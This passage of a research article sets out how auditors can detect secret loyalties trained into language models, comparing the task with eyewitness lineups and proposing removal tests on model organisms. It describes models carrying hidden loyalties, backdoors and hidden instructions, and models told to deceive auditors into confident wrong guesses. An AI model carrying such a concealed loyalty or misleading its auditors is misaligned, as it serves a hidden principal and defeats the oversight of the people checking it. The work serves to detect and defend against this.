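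Audits have a similar weakness. Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor drew many loyal-looking answers from a small model with no loyalty training, and the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Nobody has repeated the test with an auditor that didn't know the name, so we can't tell whether this knowledge caused the false alarms. But an auditor that knows which answer counts as a success can easily write a conversation that leads to it.

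### When "none of these" absorbs everything

If a test never names an innocent party, that may be because it never names anyone. Amram's experiment with six possible instructions shows how this can happen with language models.

Amram asked a small language model, Olmo 3, for short answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change. The model had either one of five hidden instructions or none. Two of the instructions described a secret wish, either to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend, but told the model to behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to act on the wish. The other three described a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and an open love of trains. Amram removed any answers that gave the instruction away, and the rest looked ordinary.

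One method of identifying the instruction used a base model, a text predictor that has not yet been trained to be an assistant. For each of the six possible instructions, Amram wrote a short description of an assistant, placed it above the question, and calculated the probability the base model assigned to the answer. Amram then added up the log-probabilities over several answers and chose the description with the highest total. The other method asked GPT-4.1 and the assistant version of Olmo to read an answer and choose among the six instructions.

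| Method | Correct instruction identified |
|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| Base model, ten answers | 50% |
| Base model, thirty answers | 56% |
| Assistant models asked to choose | About 17% |

The assistant models mostly chose "no prompt", the option for no added instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured it on 91% of answers and Olmo on 62%. Combining more answers did not help, because the totals gave the same option whichever instruction had produced the text.

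The base model could make the same mistake. Amram had to leave a description of a "helpful, harmless and honest" assistant off the list, because the base model rated it the best explanation of any text an assistant had written.

A catch-all option can win like this because it has an advantage unrelated to the question. Suppose "no prompt" gains 0.5 in log-probability on every answer because it describes ordinary text well, while the true instruction gains 0.2 because it is true. After 30 answers, "no prompt" leads by nine. If the auditor measures that advantage on other texts and subtracts it, the true instruction leads by six.

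Amram tried a correction of this kind, using each option's average score on other questions. It raised the base model's accuracy on thirty answers to 62%, but the assistant models reached only 17% and 23%. Their preference for "no prompt" therefore explained only part of their low accuracy, since they could hardly tell the instructions apart even without it.

An auditor may also want an option for a loyalty to somebody who isn't on the list. Amram's results suggest that a vague description would work poorly as that option. A description of an assistant with an unspecified hidden intention separated the secretly harmful model's answers from ordinary ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it separated the openly owl-loving model's answers even better, at 1.00, although that model had no hidden intention. The description was mostly detecting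 that the model had received some unusual instruction. In an audit, an option labelled "loyal to someone else" could similarly detect an odd writing style instead of a hidden loyalty.

These experiments used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and put the intention in an instruction instead of training it into the model. The correct instruction was always among the six. The results show that a judge's choice of "none" can be uninformative, but they don't show how well the base-model method would work when the loyalty is trained into the model or the list is incomplete.

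### Running the comparison in an audit

For the crane model, the auditor could use the same 200 tenders for every candidate, changing only the candidate's name and starting a new conversation each time. Norrvik, Brackwell and every control then face the same fixed rival, so an easy or difficult tender affects them all equally. The candidate's bid comes first in half of the conversations and second in the other half.

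Some indirect evidence supports testing each candidate in a separate run. Amram found that scoring each answer alone and adding up the results worked better than also showing the model the earlier answers. That experiment separated answers, not candidates, so applying its result to candidates is an inference.

The auditor should also test the candidates in random order. Order matters even though each conversation starts fresh, because a company may update its model during the audit. If the auditor had tested Norrvik on Monday and the controls on Friday, the effect of a Wednesday update could be mistaken for a loyalty. This precaution comes from ordinary experimental practice, not from lineup research.

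After the crane model has answered, software can replace the candidate's name with "Bidder A" and the rival's with "Bidder B", then mix the transcripts from the suspects, the controls and the reference model. The judge reads one transcript at a time without being told which group it belongs to. Details such as a product name may still give the suspect away, so the auditor can ask the judge to guess which transcripts concern a suspect. If the judge does clearly better than chance, the blinding has failed. Nobody has measured how much this kind of blinding improves audits for secret loyalties.

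The question should make it easy for the judge to answer "no". "Which company is this model loyal to?" implies that there is one, as did the instructions that Malpass and Devine gave to their first group. It is better to ask whether the model's answer favours Bidder A more than the two bids justify, on a scale from strongly against to strongly for. The judge then never has to choose between a list of names and "none of these", so there is no catch-all option for the judge to overuse. The wording could still affect the scores. Amram recommends trying several phrasings of each hypothesis, and an auditor can do the same with the question to check whether the ranking of candidates stays the same.

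The auditor should finish every run before comparing candidates, even if an early candidate scores very high. By then, comparing them only takes arithmetic on saved scores, so it can't influence how the judge read the transcripts. The argument for testing every candidate is mathematical and doesn't depend on how closely models resemble witnesses, although the size of the benefit depends on the assumed scores.

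Fixed tenders can miss a trigger that nobody thought to include in the 200. An automated auditor that improvises may find it, because it can follow up a suspicious answer. The two approaches can be combined by letting the improvising system explore with full knowledge of the suspect, then turning whatever it finds into new fixed tenders for all the candidates. The exploratory conversations should not count towards Norrvik's score, because no control went through the same questioning.

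## Turning scores into confidence and a rule for abstaining

After all the runs, the auditor has a score for each candidate and must decide whether the highest score justifies naming that candidate. That depends on how often a score that high is right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the identifications are correct. If witnesses are well calibrated, 80% of the identifications they make with 80% confidence are correct. An auditor who named many candidates with 97% confidence, as in the Brackwell example, and was right about half the time would be badly calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. If half of all suspects are guilty, a witness who reports 50% confidence for every suspect is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

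### How much a confident witness is worth

Some American courts advise jurors to disregard a witness's confidence, largely because early studies found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the correlation is the wrong measure. Suppose half the witnesses in a group say they are 70% sure and are right 70% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. The witnesses are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation is only about 0.12 because their confidence hardly varies.

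Wixted and Wells asked instead how often an identified suspect was guilty at each level of witness confidence. Across 15 experiments, the identified suspect was guilty an average of 64% of the time when witnesses were 0–20% confident, and 97% of the time when they were 90–100% confident. Most of the experiments had equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, so choosing at random would have given 50%.

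The claim of such high accuracy is limited to "pristine" conditions: a fair lineup with one suspect, an administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect, a warning that the culprit may be absent, and a statement of confidence immediately after the choice.

Wixted and Mickes found that confident witnesses were about 97% accurate in a laboratory study of 6,230 people, and estimated much the same accuracy for the Houston robbery cases. Their counts from the laboratory study show how much this accuracy depends on fillers. The table covers the study's 2,773 simultaneous lineups, about half of which contained the culprit.

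| Witness's confidence | Correct, counting only choices of a suspect | Correct, counting all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 80% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 92% | 57% |
| 90–100% | 98% | 86% |

The most confident witnesses chose 414 guilty suspects, 60 fillers and an estimated 9 innocent suspects. The middle column leaves out the fillers, but an audit without controls has none to leave out, so the right-hand column is the better guide for such an audit.

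Based on these counts, if police treated anything short of high confidence as no identification, the share of witnesses who chose someone from a culprit-absent lineup would fall from 40% to 4%, but the share who correctly identified the culprit would also fall, from 64% to 30%.

At the 35% base rate estimated for Houston, the 98% in the middle column would fall only to about 96%, while the 80%, which rests on weaker evidence, would fall to about 68%.

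### When confidence misleads

Unfair lineups are the most obvious cause of errors in confident identifications. Wixted and Wells calculate that in the experiment with distinctive facial marks, confident identifications were about 86% accurate when the lineup was fair and 66% accurate when only the suspect had the mark. In another experiment, which used a slightly altered photograph of the culprit as the innocent suspect, confident identifications were about 70% accurate.

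In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) fitted a statistical model to the choices and confidence ratings of 1,565 people. Witnesses who chose a suspect because he stood out, without recognising him, were more likely to be highly confident than witnesses who guessed.

Weak memories cause a different problem. In the laboratory study that Wixted and Mickes analysed, people saw the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. The number of confident identifications of a suspect fell from more than 400 at the shortest distance to 33 at the longest, but 89% of those 33 were correct. Witnesses seem to have demanded a better match when they knew they had seen less. In a harder experiment, only 19 witnesses confidently identified a suspect after viewing the culprit from 20 metres, and 63% of them were right.

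In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 people, most of them children, a theft in virtual reality. High confidence did not predict accuracy, whether participants had seen the culprits for six seconds or 34. Memory was weak in every group, and there were too few highly confident adults to plot their accuracy. Moore and colleagues also list earlier studies in which confident witnesses were less accurate than usual, including those who decided slowly or were poor at recognising faces.

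Police records suggest that eyewitness confidence is useful outside the laboratory, but as a coarser measure. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) found that more confident identifications generally went with stronger independent evidence against the suspect, but the evidence was not meaningfully stronger at high confidence than at moderate confidence.

For an auditor, the same score can mean different things in different tests. A score of 80 from a judge model might be reliable when the loyalty is strong and the controls are well matched, but nearly useless when the loyalty is weak and the controls are poorly matched. Some witnesses become more cautious when their evidence is poor, but nobody has shown that judge models do.

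### Why "no one" is harder to be sure of

Confidence is less informative when a witness rejects a lineup. Wixted and Wells report a noticeably weaker relation between confidence and accuracy for rejections. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) states that the relation holds only for witnesses who choose someone. In the simultaneous lineups in the table above, 26% of rejections were wrong.

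A simple model suggests one reason. Suppose a lineup has six people, and each gets a score for how well they match the witness's memory. An innocent person's score averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The culprit's score averages 2, and he is equally likely to be present or absent. The witness chooses the person with the highest score if that score exceeds 1.4.

| Best match in the lineup | Witness's decision | Probability that the culprit is there |
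|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reject | 12% |
| 1.4 | Borderline | 38% |
| 3 | Choose | 91% |
| 4 | Choose | 99% |

A very good best match is strong evidence that the culprit is present, and a very poor one would be strong evidence that he is absent. Very poor best matches are rare, however, because at least one of six innocent people usually matches fairly well by luck. In about four out of five correct rejections, the best match lies between 0.5 and 1.4, so most rejections rest on similar, moderate evidence. The best of 25 innocent candidates is even less likely to score badly, so an auditor who names no one from a long list has little reason to be very sure that the principal is missing.

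### Confidence that grows afterwards

In 1985 a jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape after the victim, Jennifer Thompson, confidently identified him in court. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells recount that when Thompson first picked his photograph, she hesitated for almost five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The lineup contained only suspects, and the real culprit was not among them. Police later encouraged her choice. By 2000 she remembered being completely confident from the start.

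APS describes an experiment by Wells and his colleagues that produced this change deliberately. Witnesses saw an event and then a lineup without the culprit, so anyone they chose was innocent. The experimenters told some witnesses that they had identified the suspect, and later asked all the witnesses how certain they had been when they chose. Of those who received no feedback, 11% said they had been positive or nearly positive, compared with 45% of those told they had identified the suspect.

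Feedback has a smaller effect on witnesses who are right, so it narrows the difference in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses. It can also be unintentional. Wixted and Wells describe an experiment in which some lineup administrators believed that a particular member was the culprit. Witnesses who picked that person were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief. Every administrator denied giving feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

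Wells and other researchers recommended in 2020 that police record a witness's confidence immediately, including when the witness picks a filler or rejects the lineup. An experiment by Bell and colleagues supports treating choice and confidence as separate measurements. They told participants, regardless of accuracy, that most people had given either the same answer or a different one. This feedback changed participants' confidence but not the estimates, from the researchers' statistical model, of how often participants had detected the culprit or guessed.

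An auditor's interpretation of a saved score can drift in this way, even though the score itself cannot. A reviewer who rated a transcript as ambiguous may remember it as damning after learning that it concerned Norrvik, the main suspect. The auditor should save each rating before revealing the names and base the decision on those saved ratings. The auditor should also fix the threshold before seeing the scores, since someone who knows that Brackwell scored 3.1 can easily find reasons to set it at 3.

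### Three ways to decide when to name no one

An auditor can require a minimum score, a minimum gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, or both. In the invented cases below, each score is how many standard deviations a candidate is above the average control. The list is short, and the crane model is always loyal to Norrvik.

| Situation | Best score | Runner-up's score | Minimum score of 3 | Minimum gap of 1.5 | Both |
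|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norrvik missing, one lookalike | Brackwell, 3.6 | 1.1 | Brackwell | Brackwell | Brackwell |
| Norrvik missing, two lookalikes | Brackwell, 3.6 | 3.3 | Brackwell | No one | No one |
| Norrvik missing, no lookalike | Brackwell, 1.9 | 0.2 | No one | Brackwell | No one |
| Norrvik listed with a lookalike | Norrvik, 3.9 | 3.2 | Norrvik | No one | No one |

As in the earlier WITNESS example, a minimum score alone fails against a close lookalike, and a minimum gap alone fails when the other candidates score poorly. Wixted and Wells cite evidence that weak alternatives can mislead witnesses too, because adding fillers who look nothing like the culprit makes witnesses more confident when they choose an innocent lookalike.

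Dingeto (2026) met a related problem in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* when trying to tell whether a model was hiding an answer or did not know it. The method uses the model's activations to score how strongly the model appears to recognise each possible answer. For open-ended questions, Dingeto collected possible answers from the model, then compared the top score with the score of the answer the model had given. The difference between these scores was a poor way to tell hiding from not knowing, because some answer on the list always looked recognised. The top score alone worked better.

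Requiring both a high score and a large gap avoids two of the three false accusations in the table. But in the last row, it makes the auditor miss Norrvik, which is on the list and has the highest score. An auditor who groups close lookalikes before measuring the gap could at least report that the evidence points to Norrvik or a similar firm.

A weighted mixture of score and gap, as in the WITNESS model, is more flexible than two separate minimums because a very high score can make up for a small gap. With equal weights, the four rows give 3.05, 1.95, 1.8 and 2.3. Using a threshold of 2.1, the auditor would identify Norrvik in the last row and reject Brackwell in the second and third. These numbers are invented, so they don't justify that threshold, but they show what the auditor could gain by choosing the weights from test cases.

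None of these rules helps in the first row, where Brackwell scores as a true principal would. Any threshold strict enough to reject Brackwell would also reject many true principals.

WITNESS also has a lower threshold for rejecting everyone, and Yang and colleagues explain that scores between the two count as "don't know". An auditor could do the same, for example by naming a candidate who scores above 3, reporting that nobody on the list fits if every score is below 1.5, and calling anything in between inconclusive.

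### Training a detector to reject the best match

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* identifies the language model inside a coding agent by comparing the agent's behaviour on six small programming tasks with reference samples from registered models. It sets the weights for the score and the gap using test cases. A separate detector can veto the closest match.

The detector uses logistic regression to combine three measurements into a single score between 0 and 1: the strength of the best match, its lead over the other registered models and its distance from the reference samples. The system accepts the match if this score reaches a threshold and otherwise reports the model as unknown.

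The experiment used 16 registered models and eight unregistered ones. The researchers used four of the unregistered models to help train the detector and kept the other four for the final test. They ran it with three harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files and run code.

| Harness | Registered models correctly identified and accepted | Unregistered models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
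| OpenCode | 76% | 15% |
| OpenHands | 71% | 12% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73% | 12% |

When all 24 models were registered and the system always had to choose one, it was right 91–99% of the time. Allowing it to reject a match therefore considerably reduced correct identifications. An older method, LLMmap, wrongly accepted 90–100% of the unregistered samples, but its detector had not been trained on any unregistered models.

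The researchers also tried using more of their calibration data to train the detector and less to set its threshold. Wrong acceptances fell to 2.5%, but correct identifications fell to 59%. Which version is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

These results are about identifying a model, not its loyalty. The final test included only four unregistered models, all from families with other members on the register. To train a similar detector for loyalties, an auditor would need models loyal to principals outside the list, as well as models with no loyalty. The detector might still fail on a kind of principal it wasn't trained on.

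### What a mistake costs

The right bar depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed principal. Let *p* be the probability that the best candidate is the principal, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of failing to name the candidate if it is the principal. The expected costs are then:

- naming the candidate: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- naming no one: *p* × *M*

Naming the candidate is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which gives

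*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed principal, and to 99% if it is 99 times as harmful. When the true principal is someone other than the accused candidate, the auditor misses that principal with or without the accusation, so *F* includes only the extra harm the accusation does.

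In this rule, *p* has to account for the possibilities that the principal is unlisted and that the model has no hidden loyalty. In the earlier example with 60% coverage, a named candidate was right 39% of the time, so naming someone makes sense only if missing the principal is at least one and a half times as bad as accusing an innocent party.

An auditor can require a different probability for each possible action. Publicly accusing Norrvik might require 99%. Checking who at the developer had contact with Norrvik does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 10% probability may justify it. The harm can also differ between candidates, since a false accusation may ruin an individual engineer but barely affect a government.

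The auditor needs a calibrated *p*, but calibration on models that do not try to mislead may not hold for models that do. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, found that models instructed to deceive could lead auditing methods to confident wrong guesses.

### Raising the bar for a longer list

An auditor who can't put a number on *p* can still limit how often the procedure names an innocent candidate. Suppose the scores of innocent candidates are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that all *n* of them stay below a threshold *z* is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that one of them does. To keep the overall false naming rate at 5%, the auditor solves

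Φ(*z*)ⁿ = 0.95

The table's last column shows how often the true principal would pass the resulting threshold if its score averaged four standard deviations above an innocent candidate's.

| Candidates | Chance that one innocent candidate passes | Threshold, in standard deviations | True principal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1.64 | 99% |
| 25 | 1 in 490 | 2.87 | 87% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,950 | 3.28 | 76% |
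| 500 | 1 in 9,750 | 3.71 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 4.05 | 48% |

The threshold rises slowly as the candidate list grows, but a loyalty that an auditor would usually catch with 25 candidates goes undetected about half the time with 2,000.

Even with a 5% false naming rate, a named candidate can be unlikely to be the principal. The average candidate in the earlier example started with a 0.24% probability of being the principal. Under the table's assumptions, a score of exactly 2.87 is about 32 times as probable for the true principal as for an innocent candidate, which raises that 0.24% to only about 7%. The candidate would have to score about 4.06 to reach the 90% bar.

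The thresholds also assume that the auditor knows the average and spread of innocent scores. With 20 controls, both are rough estimates, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the threshold for 25 candidates from 2.87 to about 3.3. For 2,000 candidates, the bell curve predicts that only one innocent score in 39,000 will reach the threshold, and no realistic set of controls could confirm that prediction. If extreme scores are more common than predicted, the auditor will make more false accusations than planned.

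When innocent candidates' scores are positively correlated, there are fewer independent chances of a false match, so the threshold can be slightly lower. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, a threshold of 2.87 would lead to naming an innocent candidate in only about 3% of audits, and a threshold of 2.71 would be enough to keep that rate at 5%.

The auditor can detect the true principal more often by using the controls to estimate the shared part of the scores and subtracting it. With a correlation of 0.5, a true principal whose score averaged three standard deviations above an innocent candidate's would pass the 2.71 threshold about 61% of the time. If the subtraction worked perfectly, the remaining scores would vary less, and the principal would pass a new threshold of 2.87 more than 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe a model in which witnesses make a similar correction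 by comparing each face with the lineup's average, which helps them discriminate better when the match scores are more strongly correlated.

Correlation between a listed candidate and the true principal is more dangerous. All these thresholds are valid only if, when Norrvik is missing, the remaining candidates score like innocent ones. If the model's loyalty to Norrvik also raises Brackwell's average score by three standard deviations, Brackwell will pass the 2.87 threshold about 55% of the time. The 5% rate therefore holds only for models that have no loyalty, or whose loyalty doesn't raise the score of anyone on the list.

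### Asking a judge model to abstain

Telling a judge model the rule and letting it decide when to abstain would be simpler. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether language models follow such a rule when they answer factual questions. Moon gave the model a threshold, such as 75%, and told it to abstain if its probability of being correct was lower. The prompt also explained the scoring, which rewarded exactly that policy. A 90% threshold corresponds to the cost rule when a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed principal.

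Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. At the 75% threshold, all 12 scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when properly cautious models would have abstained more.

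The models were also inconsistent. Without the extra instruction, on up to 40% of questions, one version made decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct. If that probability was 70%, for example, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

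Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In another study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. None of these experiments asked a model to judge transcripts for signs of loyalty, and newer models may follow the rule more closely.

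An auditor can check whether a judge uses the confidence threshold in its instruction by changing only that number. If the judge makes the same accusations at 50% and at 95%, it is not using the threshold. The "none of these" problem described earlier is another reason to have the judge rate each transcript and to apply the threshold outside the model.

Moon also tried an external threshold. Raising it never produces more answers, but it still needs a calibrated score. When Moon calibrated the scores on the evaluation questions themselves, the threshold clearly outperformed the "I abstain" instruction at a 50% bar. When Moon calibrated them on different questions, the threshold did worse than the instruction at a 75% bar. A threshold an auditor tunes on models loyal to politicians may likewise be wrong for a model loyal to a crane manufacturer.

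## Checking the procedure by removing a known principal

An auditor can measure how often a procedure names an innocent party by trying it on models whose principals are known. Researchers make these models, called model organisms, by training in a known hidden behaviour so that they can test ways of finding it. In a removal test, the auditor deletes a model organism's principal from the candidate list, runs the whole procedure and checks whether it still names someone. Wells tested witnesses in much the same way, by taking the culprit out of the lineup.

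### The test step by step

1. Collect models loyal to known principals, along with models that had similar training but no loyalty. Split them into a tuning group and a test group, with no principal in both.
2. Use the tuning group to set the threshold, then fix the whole procedure.
3. Run it on each loyal model in the test group with the true principal on the list.
4. Delete the principal, put nobody in its place and run the procedure again.
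5. Put a close neighbour in the principal's place and run it a third time.
6. Run the procedure with the full list on the models that have no loyalty.
7. For each condition, count how often the procedure names the right candidate, a wrong one or nobody.

Step 4 leaves the gap unfilled, so the deletion is the only change and any new wrong name must result from it. Step 5 is harder because the model's loyalty may have spread to the neighbour.

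If the procedure scores each candidate separately, step 4 needs no new conversations. The auditor drops one row from the saved scores and applies the rule again. If a judge model reads the whole list at once, the auditor has to run it again on the shortened list. Audit participants should not know whether a name is missing or which one it is.

Here are invented results for 60 loyal models, each with a different principal, and 60 models with no loyalty.

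| Condition | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal listed | 36 | 3 | 21 |
| Principal deleted | – | 12 | 48 |
| Neighbour in its place | – | 27 | 33 |
| No loyalty | – | 3 | 57 |

An auditor who ran only the first condition would see three wrong names in 60 and might conclude that the procedure rarely accuses an innocent party. Deleting the principal raises that to 12, or to 27 with a neighbour on the list. The earlier estimate of how strongly naming a candidate counts as evidence assumed the same rates (60%, 5%, 20% and 5%). A removal test would replace those assumptions with rough measurements. Twelve wrong names in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 32%.

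The auditor can also compare each model's results across the two conditions, whereas Wells had to compare different groups of witnesses. If, after the deletion, the procedure gives a wrong name for 10 of the 36 models it had identified correctly, the auditor can look up which names it gave and why.

### What published audits have tested

No published audit of secret loyalties appears to include a removal test, so these steps are a proposal. The closest published tests identify the language model behind an agent. *CAPTA* and *Who Is Behind the Harness?* both included models that were not on their lists. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, related models were on the list, so its test resembles the neighbour condition.

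Audits for hidden behaviours usually use an easier test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

This is a reasonable way to compare auditing tools, but it cannot measure false naming. The agent is not penalized for nine wrong guesses and cannot answer that there is nothing to find. If an auditor of loyalties could name ten of 25 equally likely candidates, guessing at random would succeed 40% of the time. The agent did pursue some false leads when Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' activations to make them more honest, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

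*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a report from a hackathon in July 2026, describes an audit of a model whose principal the organisers had not disclosed. The auditor gave the model identical business and legal scenarios about a target company and a control company, and found that it treated the target more leniently. The report doesn't describe a run with the true principal removed, so we can't tell whether some other company would have looked just as favoured. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for evaluations that test a prioritised set of principals with matched controls. These evaluations would produce the scores needed for a removal test.

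### Deleting the principal from a real audit

Lamerton and Roger published enough detail to try removing the known principal without rerunning their audit. They audited their medium-sized model for loyalty to its true principal, whom they call A, then repeated the audit with four other politicians in A's place. The auditors knew what activated the loyalty. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 50 responses about each politician.

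| Politician | Responses showing the loyalty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A, the true principal | 9 of 50 (18%) | 10–31% |
| Highest of the four alternatives | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3–19% |
| Lowest of the four alternatives | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1–14% |

The intervals for A and the highest alternative overlap a good deal. If both had the same true rate, a gap of ten points or more would occur about 23% of the time. The evidence against A is stronger when the four alternatives are combined. Together, they showed the loyalty in 5–7% of 200 responses, and a difference from A this large would occur by chance at most about 3% of the time.

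The next table shows the results of applying six possible rules to these results, with A listed and with A deleted. The last column covers the variant that Lamerton and Roger trained without examples of refusing to act for other politicians. In that variant, the closest politician scored 53% and the next scored 25%, compared with 77% for A.

| Rule for naming the highest scorer | A listed | A deleted | Variant, A deleted |
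|---|---|---|---|
| Always name it | A | An alternative | Closest politician |
| It scores at least 5% | A | An alternative | Closest politician |
| It scores at least 15% | A | No one | Closest politician |
| It leads the runner-up by 5 points | A | No one | Closest politician |
| Its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant | No one | No one | No one |
| Its lead over all the others combined is statistically significant | A | No one | Closest politician |

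Three rules give the right answer whether or not A is included, but all three wrongly name the closest politician in the variant. The only rule that never names the wrong politician also fails to name A. It abstains in the last column mainly because the runner-up there appeared in only four conversations.

Raising the variant's minimum gap would not help, although an auditor might reasonably set higher thresholds for it because its scores come from a different test. A led the closest politician by 24 points, and with A removed, that politician leads the next by 28. Any minimum gap that accepts A would also accept the wrong politician.

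The three successful rules also benefit from hindsight, because a 15% bar is easy to choose after seeing scores of 18% and 8%. Suppose that A's true rate is 18%, the alternatives' true rates are 8%, 6%, 6% and 4%, and responses are independent. If the auditor repeated the audit with 50 new responses per politician, A would reach the 15% bar only about 70% of the time. With A deleted, at least one alternative would reach it about 6% of the time. Lowering the bar to 12% would raise these figures to 91% and 34%.

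More responses would help. With 200 responses per politician and a bar of 13%, A would pass about 97% of the time and an alternative about 1% of the time. The auditor would need about 180 responses per politician to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference between true rates of 18% and 8%.

The answers also need checking by people, who confirmed only 71 of the 106 responses that the judge model had flagged across all the audits using these five techniques. If the judge wrongly flags responses equally often for every politician, the false flags raise the innocent politicians' scores by a larger proportion than A's, so a threshold that suits one judge may not suit another.

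A removal test tells an auditor little if the audit's scores don't distinguish the principal from the other candidates. When Lamerton and Roger ran the Petri auditing tool with each politician's name but without the condition that activates the loyalty, A did not stand out from the alternatives. A strict rule applied to those scores would name nobody whether or not A was on the list, so the auditor also has to report how often the procedure names the right principal when it is listed.

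### How many trials are enough

Suppose the procedure names nobody in 20 removal trials. The true false naming rate could still be about 14%, because a procedure with that rate has a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 20 independent trials. In general, zero mistakes in *n* independent trials rule out rates above *r*, with 95% confidence, where

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

For *r* = 5%, *n* is 59. The number rises quickly if the auditor wants a lower rate or the procedure makes a mistake.

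| False namings observed | Trials to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good procedure can easily fail a test this small. A procedure with a true error rate of 2% has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating an error rate below 5%, the auditor should plan for about 230 trials and accept up to six mistakes. The auditor should choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good will understate the error rate.

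A trial here is one complete audit of one model, ending in a name or an abstention. A thousand conversations with the crane model make its scores more precise but still produce only one decision about one loyalty. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* similarly counts six runs of a coding agent as one sample because the system needs all six to make one identification.

Repeating the whole audit on the same model adds less than it seems to. If Brackwell resembles Norrvik, the procedure may name Brackwell every time Norrvik is missing. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials,

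*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of models, *k* is the number of audits of each and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same model. Suppose an auditor runs ten audits on each of six models and makes no mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 audits are worth about 11 independent ones, and the true false naming rate could still be as high as about 24%. If the same model always gives the same result, they are worth six, and the rate could be as high as 39%.

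Models that share a principal also provide less evidence that the procedure works than models with different principals. Lamerton and Roger trained seven loyal models, but all seven serve the same politician and come from the same family of base models. Four of the 56 models in *AuditBench* are loyal to Russia, one for each combination of two ways of installing the loyalty and two ways of training the model not to confess. A procedure that worked on all eleven models would have been tested on only two principals.

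Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 synthetic conversations to install one loyalty, so installing loyalties to 59 principals at that rate would take about 3.5 million. A simpler loyalty might need far fewer. In the same study, a standard backdoor worked reliably after fewer than 1,000 examples, but it would be a poor substitute for a loyalty.

### Does the way a loyalty was installed matter?

A removal test measures error rates on models that researchers built, and a real attacker may build a loyalty differently. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the training method affects the chance of finding a hidden behaviour.

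They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model on demonstrations of the quirk, documents that contained it, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated material. The seventh added the quirk to the data for one of the last stages of the model's original training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise in a real model.

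They also made 96 more models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. These "students" learned the quirk from a model of a different family, which either had it from training or was following an instruction to show it. (One student produced incoherent text, so they left it out.)

A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most models showed their quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the model that had the same quirk worked into its original training. Then they tried to identify the quirks with four methods that read or alter a model's activations. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

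| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a directly trained model, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

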